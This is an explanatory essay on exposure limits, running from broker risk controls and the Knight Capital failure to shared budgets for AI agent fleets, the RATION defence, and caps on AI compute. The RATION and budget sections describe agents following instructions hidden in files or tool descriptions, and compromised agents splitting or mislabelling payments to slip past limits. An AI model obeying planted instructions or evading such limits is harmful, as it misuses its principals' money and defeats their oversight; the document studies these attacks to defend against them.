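Most investors reach a stock exchange through a broker. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has required every broker with direct access to an exchange to limit the financial risk of that access (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011).

The broker must set a credit or capital threshold for each customer and another for itself. These thresholds are exposure limits, because the broker's system must reject any order that would exceed them. Suppose a fund has a limit of $10 million, already holds $7 million of shares, and has $2 million of orders waiting. If it tries to buy another $1.5 million, the total would be $10.5 million, so the system must reject the order before it reaches the exchange. The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders of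 an implausible size or price.

The rule requires brokers to set "appropriate" thresholds but gives no dollar figure, whereas the law sets numerical limits on radiation doses and exempted robotaxis. Brokers have a good reason to choose sensibly, since they may have to pay if a customer cannot, but less reason to consider the harm that a burst of bad orders does to everyone else in the market.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them to get a trade through. It must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The SEC can inspect the records, but the rule doesn't require an independent audit.

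### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function divided a customer's order into small ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without checking that the function still worked. The new code then reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened, the eighth server started sending small orders, with nothing to stop it once a customer's order was complete.

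While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. These positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The malfunction also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

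Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. At the average pace of the malfunction, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. Staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alarm, and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which reactivated the old function on those as well.

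Knight's yearly checks had not helped. Compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. An outside auditor working from the same list of controls might well have passed Knight too. The first auditors under the Digital Services Act similarly mostly checked whether companies had documented a process.

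Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the malfunction had already cost the firm, so it probably added little to the incentive to avoid another one. The settlement's other main requirement was more useful. Knight had to hire an independent consultant, whom SEC staff could reject, to examine its software development and check whether its limits could stop an order.

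### The European rules

The EU applies similar limits to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before using an algorithm, a firm must cap the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, the number of financial instruments it trades and the number of markets it uses. The same text still appears in the handbook of Britain's financial regulator, the FCA.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires a firm to assess itself every year. Its risk managers write a report on its algorithms, controls and compliance, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and its senior managers approve it. The firm must correct every deficiency listed in the report. It must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message traffic and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

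This is more demanding than the American review because it specifies who does the work and includes a numerical test. But everyone involved works for the firm. A volume test might also have missed Knight's fault, which came from a function that nobody intended to run.

European rules also require someone designated by senior managers to review each material change to a trading system before it goes live. This requirement is closer to what Knight needed, since Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation. A reviewer could have prevented the loss, but only by checking all eight servers as well as the code.

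In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that covers the use of AI in trading. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, supervisors should check how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessment. Firms should also guard against a series of small updates that together change a model's output substantially, even though each is too small to require a test.

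### Agents with their own accounts

Ordinary investors can now use trading software too. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* reports that Robinhood, an American online broker, lets customers connect an AI agent to a separate trading account. The agent can trade only with money the customer has moved into that account. Customers can also give an agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit and require their own approval for each purchase. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Robinhood announced trading agents for millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

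These are sound limits for one customer. Someone who gives an agent $1,000 to trade shares can lose that $1,000 but not their savings. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, Robinhood still warns that such trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also holds customers responsible for every trade their agents make.

The limits do much less for the market as a whole. If a million customers each gave an agent $1,000, the agents would control $1 billion, and many would run on the same few models and read the same news. They might all sell the same share in the same minute without any of them exceeding its limit. *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Democratic members of a House committee asked the SEC in June 2026 for its views on AI agents at retail brokers and listed market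 integrity among their concerns.

### One budget for a whole fleet

A company that runs many agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose to solve it with an *irreversibility budget*, a kind of *exposure budget*, which is a total allowance for a period from which the company deducts each action. In their example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one line of products and allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day across all 50.

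On most days the agents order at different times and stay well within that amount. Then a supplier's price jumps, and every agent decides to buy before it rises further. If each places one order for the $50,000 maximum, the 50 agents together commit $2.5 million. Every order is within the individual cap, so a check on each order finds nothing wrong.

The company would not lose the whole $2.5 million, because it could cancel some orders, return some goods and resell others. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore charge each action only for the loss likely to remain after such recovery. A draft order that the company can cancel free of charge costs the budget almost nothing, while a signed long-term contract costs a great deal. The system works in four steps:

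1. An agent proposes an action, such as placing an order.
2. The software that runs the agents identifies the type of action and looks up its charge. The agent has no say in the charge.
3. The software adds the charge to the amounts already spent or reserved by that agent, its group and the whole company. If any of the three totals would exceed its budget, it refuses the action or refers it to a person.
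4. If the action goes ahead, the charge stays on the account until the next period. If the agent cancels, the software releases the reserved amount.

The charge is deliberately cautious. In the example, the company recovers an average of 75% of an order's value and loses 25%. Because recovery varies, the charge is set higher, at 52% of the order's value, a level the loss exceeds only one time in 20. A $50,000 order uses $26,000 of the budget, so nine such orders use $234,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, which is over the budget, so the software rejects it.

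The next table compares this with two simpler rules, for a day when all 50 agents try to place one maximum order.

| Rule | Orders allowed | Total ordered | Average loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cap of $50,000 | 50 | $2.5 million | $625,000 |
| Shared cap of $250,000 on the value of orders | 5 | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| Shared irreversibility budget of $250,000 | 9 | $450,000 | $112,500 |

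The company could instead lower the individual caps. To guarantee that 50 agents together stayed within $250,000, it would have to give each a budget of $5,000, enough for an order of about $9,600. But a typical order in the example is worth $15,000, so most agents could not do their normal work even on a day when the others bought nothing. A shared budget lets a busy agent use what the others don't need.

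Earlier proposals also deduct risky actions from a budget, but for one agent at a time. For instance, *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes software that prices each action in advance, like a small insurance policy, and compares the price with the agent's remaining reserve. If the reserve is too small, the software substitutes a safer action or asks for help. This stops one agent from taking a long series of small risks, but if the 50 purchasing agents had separate reserves, they could still all buy at once.

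### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their budget in a computer simulation of 50 agents placing orders over 1,000 time steps. For 50 of those steps, a price alert made each agent 100 times as likely to order as usual. The researchers ran the simulation 300 times under each rule.

With individual caps alone, the fleet lost more than the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs, with an average loss of about $600,000. With the shared budget, it never exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss was about $120,000.

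The difference grew with the size of the fleet. Individual caps were safe with 10 agents, but 200 agents lost 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 agents lost 48 times, or about $12 million. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 as the fleet grew from 50 agents to 1,000, so the multiple rose twentyfold. A company with 1,000 agents would probably accept a larger loss than one with 50. If its tolerance grew in proportion to the fleet, losses under individual caps would be about 2.4 times the tolerance at any fleet size.

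The shared budget prevents losses by blocking orders. It allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during it. Orders during the alert also used up the budget, so agents could not place routine orders afterwards until the next period began. The simulation doesn't estimate the cost of blocking these orders. Blocking some of them would be expensive, since the company may want to buy before the price rises further.

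Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried several ways to reduce this loss of work. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the work after the alert, and added $75,000 of exposure that the authority had knowingly accepted. Separate budgets for different groups of agents also helped. When one group misbehaved, limiting it to 60% of the company's budget raised the share of work that another group could complete from 48% to 89%. Doubling the company's budget was riskier, because the fleet then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

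Another test used a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once their observed losses reach the tolerance. With instant information, it kept the average loss to 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 time steps, as long as the price alert, the average loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as having no breaker, because the agents had already placed the orders by the time it stopped them. Knight's monitoring screen had the same weakness, because it showed trades only after they had happened and depended on a person to react.

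A shared budget is also harder to evade by splitting an action into small pieces. In one test, a group of compromised agents tried to move $1.5 million in transfers that were each below the individual cap. The individual caps let all of it through, but the shared budget stopped the transfers at $459,000 regardless of their size, because splitting a payment doesn't reduce the total charged to the budget.

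### When the charges are wrong

The budget works well only if its charges are accurate. In the main simulation, the researchers knew how much the company would recover on average and how much recovery varied, so they could calculate the right charge. A real company would have to estimate the charge. When the researchers halved the charges, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the account revealed the problem. When they quadrupled the charges, the fleet could carry out only 5% of the proposed spending. Charges that are too high are easier to correct because people notice when their agents can buy very little.

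An agent may also misdescribe its actions. If a compromised agent labels a non-refundable payment as refundable, the budget charges too little for it. In the simulation, this let attackers move $1 million and pushed the fleet over the tolerance in 77% of runs. The proposed defence infers the type of action from the tool the agent uses and the payment receipt, and applies the highest matching charge when the type is unclear. It still depends on someone writing the list of types and charges correctly.

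The hardest problem arises when one event affects every order at once. The 52% charge assumes that if the company recovers little from one order, it will probably recover more from the next. But if every buyer in an industry has bought too much of the same part, nobody can resell it. If the nine orders in the example go through and recovery falls from 75% to 25%, the company loses 75% of $450,000, or $337,500, while its account still shows $234,000. In the simulation, a fall in recovery of this size pushed the fleet over the tolerance in 59% of runs.

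The company could raise its charges when it detects such an event, but it would have to act very quickly. In a price alert lasting 50 time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance when the company reacted five steps late, and reacting ten steps late was no better than doing nothing. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing such dependent losses the central open problem.

There is some evidence that agents do act alike. The researchers examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks that test how agents use tools. In one set, agents working on different tasks came across the same malicious instruction, planted in a shared file or message. On average, 84% of the agents that met a given instruction took the same outside action. These were test environments, and a planted instruction is a stronger common cause than a price rise. Still, the result makes it hard to defend a budget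 that treats the agents' mistakes as independent. One cause can affect many agents, as a software fault can affect every car in a robotaxi fleet.

Setting the charge at the loss level exceeded one time in 20 creates another gap, because the charge doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond that level are. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing. The loss is zero in 96% of cases, so the charge is zero. Fifty agents could each take such an action without using any of the budget, with a combined expected loss of $20 million. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their measure of risk has known flaws and that the budget could use another, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. On that measure, the charge for one such action would be $8 million, which would exceed the budget.

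An outside auditor could check part of such a system fairly easily by comparing the company's account of its payments and orders with the records kept by banks and suppliers. Those records cannot confirm that the company would have recovered 75% of the money. For that, the auditor would need a history of cancellations and resales, which might not include a crisis in which the recovery rate collapsed.

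### Limits taken from the user's request

People often give an agent a limit without thinking of it as one, for example by asking for a hotel room under $200. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) use such statements to set numerical limits for each task. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes AI search and agent products.

RATION applies two kinds of limit. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any restrictions, such as a named recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. A separate program enforces these as exposure limits by blocking any action that would break them. For the second kind, RATION uses records of similar tasks to measure how many times agents used their tools, changed data or contacted someone, and how much text they processed. It sets each threshold at a level that 95% of past runs stayed below.

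The thresholds from past runs are trigger thresholds, since the agent may continue after passing one. The program pauses the agent, asks it to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. This avoids repeated interruptions during unusually long legitimate tasks, but it also lets a persistent agent go further and further past the original threshold. After six interruptions, the threshold is more than 11 times its initial value.

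Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against hidden instructions in web pages, files and other material an agent reads. On the hardest of four benchmarks, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of their users' tasks. On the other three, it cut the share from about half to 1.4% or less.

One of their tests measured how much limits on totals add to limits on single actions. Without protection, 53.7% of attacks on one benchmark succeeded. Restricting single actions based on the user's request cut this to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals, such as the number of emails in the whole task, cut it to 9.1%. Adding a list of permitted tools and the thresholds from past runs cut it to 1.4%, but this final step also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

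Attackers who know how RATION works can succeed more often. In one part of the hardest benchmark, attacks designed to defeat it succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for ordinary attacks. Most of the successful attacks altered the tool descriptions that an agent reads. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each task, no more than 1.2% succeeded.

RATION and the irreversibility budget address different failures. RATION can stop a purchasing agent from sending money to a stranger or placing the same order 30 times. But it keeps a separate count for each task, so it would let all 50 agents each make one ordinary purchase in response to the price alert. It also depends on what the user mentions. A request to "restock printer paper" contains no spending limit, and the records of past tasks count the agent's actions, not the dollars it spends.

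### Totals across companies

A shared budget protects the company that sets it. If 50 companies each run a fleet with its own budget, all of them may stay within their limits and still buy from the same supplier on the same morning. The market access rule has a similar gap. It requires each broker to add up the orders of each customer and of the firm as a whole, but nobody has to add up orders across brokers.

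When agents act together, the harm can grow much faster than the number of agents. Suppose each sale of 1,000 shares by an agent lowers the price by one cent. One agent acting alone receives $10 less than it expected. If 100 agents sell together and all receive the final price, the price falls by $1 and each receives $1,000 less, for a total of $100,000. With 100 times as many sellers, the combined loss is 10,000 times as large. Buyers gain some of what the sellers lose, but a sudden fall may force other investors to sell.

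Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, derives a similar result from a mathematical model of markets. When many traders follow correlated strategies and too few others will take the opposite side, the loss to the market as a whole rises with the square of the number of strategies. Aldridge used American share prices from 2016 to 2025 to estimate how the cost of trading shares changed over time, but did not measure losses that AI traders caused.

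The same work offers an audit that doesn't require access to the trading software. An auditor compares a strategy's positions with price changes. A strategy that tends to buy as prices rise and sell as they fall adds to the pressure on the market, while one that does the opposite relieves it. A regulator who found most agents on a market in the first group would know that their individual limits gave little protection against a sudden rush of buying or selling. The method assumes that a strategy responds in fixed proportion to price changes, which may not be true of an agent that changes its strategy in response to news.

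Auditors can check share trades this way because the trades leave records of price, quantity and time. AI purchasing agents are harder to monitor because evidence of their orders is scattered among suppliers, banks and the companies that run the agents.

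## Limits on the computing power used to run AI

Records of an AI agent's purchases may be scattered among many companies, but the agent has to run on computer chips. Some researchers therefore propose limiting the compute used to run AI models. Such limits would restrict how many copies of a model can work at once, how fast each one works, and how long it can reason before it answers. Regulators have not yet tried this, and the compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares all apply to training.

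### How many copies an allowance supports

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token it performs roughly two operations per parameter, the parameters being the numbers it learned in training. So:

copies = operations allowed per second ÷ (2 × parameters × tokens per second for each copy)

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as people speak. Each copy then needs 2 × 100 billion × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second. An allowance of 10¹⁸ operations a second, about what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed, would support:

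10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹³ = 100,000 copies

The same allowance could run 10,000 copies at ten times the speed. It could also let all 100,000 copies use ten times as many reasoning tokens per task, but they would then finish a tenth as many tasks.

Chips rarely reach full speed when they generate text. At a fifth of full speed, 1,000 H100s would run only 20,000 copies. A cap on the chips a company may use is therefore stricter than an equal cap on the operations it performs.

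### Caps and metered chips

In 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, proposed caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. He wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because he thinks nobody could control it. His plan in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, would forbid any AI output that took more than 10²⁷ operations to produce, including the model's training, and any AI system that runs faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of chips running at that speed would take 116 days to reach the limit on total operations.

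Companies would have to report to a regulator at much lower levels, above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ a second. At first they would send good-faith estimates every quarter. Later they would have to attach cryptographic proof of both figures to every output.

The speed limit is very high for most purposes. By the estimate above, it would allow one system to run 10 million copies of the example model. The limit applies to a system of connected models and software, not to a company or a country, so a company could run several systems side by side. An auditor would need a rule for when thousands of agents that send each other messages count as one system.

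Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves:

1. Each chip holds a secret key, which it uses to sign messages and to check that a licence is genuine.
2. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, issues a licence for a fixed amount of computation.
3. The chip deducts its work from the licence and stops when nothing is left.
4. To continue, the user needs a new licence. The rules could require several governors to sign it, so that no single company or government controls the supply.

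A licence for a fixed number of operations is an exposure budget that the hardware enforces. A licence for 10²⁴ operations would let 1,000 H100s run at full speed for under 12 days, so a governor could shut down a dangerous model within that time by not renewing the licence. Governors could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which other chips a chip may connect to. They could find out roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. If it returns a signed reply within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of the computer that contacted it, because no signal travels faster than light.

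According to Aguirre, current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version. He points out that Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone. That shows the method works against thieves, but a government trying to break the lock would have skilled engineers, thousands of chips to practise on, and plenty of time.

He also concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless the caps were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption. He therefore combines the caps with licensing and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm they cause even if they were not careless.

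### A draft treaty that limits training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty's training limits are far lower than Aguirre's.

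| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs a report or approval | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²² operations |
| Banned training | Above 10²⁷ operations | Above 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Running that needs reports or monitoring | Above 10¹⁸ operations a second | Any cluster larger than 16 H100s (1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second) |
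| Banned running | Above 10²⁰ operations a second | No limit on operations |

American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, check the code, and approve each run in writing. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues explain that they set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

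To enforce this, countries would register and track AI chips. They would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory onward. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an illegal training run on an unmonitored cluster would be very slow.

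The treaty affects running AI mainly through these chip rules. It defines a training run as computation that changes a model's parameters, so having an existing model reason about one problem for a month would not count. But the monitoring rule covers any large cluster that could train or run AI. A chatbot company would have to let inspectors check that its chips were only running existing models, though the limits on computing operations would not restrict how many people it served. Outside monitored facilities, the cluster rule limits how much AI can be run. Sixteen H100s could run at most about 1,600 copies of the example model, or about 300 if the chips worked at a fifth of full speed.

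Both proposals have to define what counts as an operation. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ operations a second with either 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Part of that tenfold difference probably arises because the B200 can work faster with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues deal with this by counting operations either as performed or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

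They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, imposing costs on industry, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### What providers can already measure and restrict

*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of AI. The ratings are based on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

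| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usable now (15) | Metering of tokens, including those spent on reasoning; customer identification; rate limits; access controls; output filters; restrictions on what agents may do; shutdown procedures; eight others |
| Two to three years away (2) | Logs of which parts of a model each request activates; proof that a model ran inside secure hardware |
| Needs five to ten years of research (2) | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an output; a hardware certificate for each output |
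| Speculative (1) | Metering the energy and cost of each request for regulators |

"Usable now" means that a major provider already sells the necessary technology, whether or not the result would satisfy an auditor. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those on its highest standard tier 4,000. A regulator could turn such rate limits into legal ceilings without much new engineering, but the company would still be counting its own customers' requests.

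The ratings suggest that only the early part of Aguirre's plan is practical now. Companies could base quarterly estimates on their token meters. He eventually wants a proof with every output, which would be similar to the hardware certificates that need five to ten more years of research. He also wants estimates of the energy each output uses, the only measure rated speculative.

Ansari also rates 13 of the 20 measures as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. Against a government that runs models on its own computers, 17 are rated inadequate, because almost all of the measures depend on the operator's cooperation. The other three, which include rate limits, would work partially. These ratings are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

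### Efficiency gains and a fixed cap

A fixed cap on compute restricts AI less as models improve. According to *Beyond Training*, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year, and the cost of running models at a given level is falling even faster. The next table starts from Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second and assumes that the compute needed to run a given task also falls by a factor of three each year.

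| Years later | Work possible under a fixed cap | Cap that would hold the work constant | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁰ | 100,000 |
| 2 | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 11,000 |
| 4 | 81 times | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,200 |
| 6 | 729 times | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 140 |
| 8 | 6,561 times | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 15 |

Aguirre replies that governments can lower the caps over time. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body immediately change the training thresholds and permitted cluster size in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

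Lowering the cap offsets efficiency gains for some years, but it brings more people under the rule each time. After eight years in this example, the cap would be slightly below the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of hardware for a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $29,000 in 2033. A regulator would be inspecting small businesses and hobbyists instead of a few large companies. Aguirre accepts that compute limits may eventually become useless and would then have to be replaced by rules based on capability. He values the caps largely for the extra time they would provide.

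Scher and colleagues would also slow the efficiency gains by restricting research into better AI algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal much of it. Restricting the research addresses the cause, but it is far more intrusive than reading a meter, and much of the research that makes dangerous models cheaper to run does the same for harmless ones. A cap on the computing power used to run AI would make the problem worse by giving every company another reason to look for efficiencies.

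### Harmless and harmful uses, and small clusters

A compute meter counts operations without identifying their purpose. Writing a 300-token phishing email takes the example model about 6 × 10¹³ operations. At full speed, 1,000 H100s, a cluster just large enough to fall under Aguirre's reporting duty, could write a million such emails in a minute. A cap low enough to prevent mass phishing would also prevent almost every useful service.

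Logs of which parts of a model each request activates might eventually show the broad type of work, such as coding or recalling facts, but they would not show whether a programmer is repairing a flaw or exploiting it. Aguirre treats compute caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and would leave other harms to liability and licensing. That is reasonable if superintelligence would need enormous amounts of computation. But the compute used to run AI is a poor general measure of exposure, because some serious harms need very little of it.

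Small clusters are a bigger loophole for running AI models than for training them. Training one large model requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything, so 100 clusters of 16 H100s in different buildings can run as many copies as one cluster of 1,600. Scher and colleagues' treaty partly covers this case by treating chips "networked to perform workloads together" as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that the buildings were working together. *Beyond Training* adds that some networks already split a single request among computers owned by different people.

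The proponents would control chips from the point of manufacture. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. A register that began at the factory could therefore cover nearly all new chips, and a metered chip would stop working without a licence, even in a hidden building. Chips already hidden would be harder to bring into the system. Aguirre's plan would exempt most consumer hardware, which makes it less intrusive, but it would not count AI use at home.

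### Limiting autonomy directly

One agent that pursues a harmful goal for weeks may be more dangerous than 1,000 copies that each answer one question, even if the 1,000 copies use more compute. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure and cap an agent's autonomy, which they call agency. They divide it into three qualities:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the agent keeps its own preferences from one task to the next.
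- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking a person.
- *Goal persistence* is how long it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Developers would train a simple detector to score each quality based on the model's internal activity. A second program would adjust that activity while the model ran until the score reached a chosen level. Regulators could then set different maximum scores for different industries and an absolute maximum for all agents. An agent that helps run a power grid, for example, might be allowed high persistence but little independence.

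Boddy and Joseph have not built or tested this system, and they say it needs validation across different kinds of agents. It would address the risk more directly than a compute cap, but the score could miss autonomy that comes from outside the model. If a model tends to stop early, a short program can restart it each time, and the combined system will be persistent despite the model's low score. Both the detector and the control need access to the model's internals, and anyone running an open-weight model could switch them off.

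### Pachocki's limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI developers to agree on common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model text that it has not seen in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

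perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model assigned a probability of 50% to every correct token, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

OpenAI tests its models on internal company code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. When OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

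Pachocki's proposed limits apply to the development of models, not how widely people use them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him asking for "a first limit on development" and a statement of what developers must achieve before they exceed it. One requirement could be a better way to monitor what a model is doing than reading its written reasoning. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he gave no figure or starting date for the first limit.

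Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects training efficiency. If a company finds a way to train a better predictor with the same amount of compute, the predictor's perplexity falls. A perplexity limit would therefore not need to be lowered every year just to keep up with more efficient training.

Comparing scores between companies is harder. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is comparable with OpenAI's figure only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same method of dividing text into tokens. Most companies use different methods. A developer close to the limit would also benefit from a worse score and could get one by choosing unusually difficult test data, so an independent auditor would have to choose the data and run the test.

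The most serious gap is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might have let GPT-5.2 through. Pachocki accepts this weakness, noting in a list of the metric's problems reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric* that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A developer that stayed within his limit could still run millions of copies of a model and let each reason for days. Only a cap on the computing power used to run models would restrict this.

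## When limits and audits can be enforced

A cap on running compute, like any other limit, restrains a company only if the company expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. That depends on how likely a regulator is to notice and what the regulator can then do. In most AI cases the company keeps the records itself, so much of the difficulty is checking whether they are true.

### When breaking a limit pays

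For a company that cares only about profit, a limit deters if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the limit

Suppose a robotaxi company is allowed to run 2,500 cars but secretly runs 3,000. Each car earns $40,000 a year after costs, so the extra 500 bring in $20 million. If the regulator has a 25% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $80 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. A $10 million fine would cost the company an average of $2.5 million, leaving it $17.5 million better off.

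Some real penalties for AI developers are far smaller than that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a new Illinois law caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a certain fine of $3 million would not deter a gain of $20 million. How violations are counted can matter more than the size of each fine. If each of 500 unauthorised cars counted as a separate violation, fines of $1 million each would total $500 million. California's Adam's Law works roughly this way, with a penalty for each affected child.

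A company also cannot pay a fine larger than what it owns, so suspending its permission to operate can be a stronger threat. In the example, the 2,500 permitted cars earn $100 million a year. With a 25% chance of detection, a one-year suspension would cost the company $25 million on average, which is more than it gains from the violation. But the company has to believe that the regulator would suspend it, and a city whose residents rely on the taxis may hesitate.

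The condition assumes that companies break limits on purpose. Knight Capital exceeded its $2 million limit by accident, and it lost far more from the malfunction than from the fine. A penalty can prevent accidents only indirectly, by giving companies another reason to pay for testing and controls.

### Checking a random sample

Random checks are a cheap way to raise the chance of detection. If a share *q* of a company's records breaks the rule, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. So:

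chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of records break the rule, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). For the same chance, an auditor needs only 29 checks if 10% of records break the rule, but about 3,000 if 0.1% do. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion conversations as on 100,000. Essentially the same calculation gives the 275 million miles that driverless cars must cover without a death.

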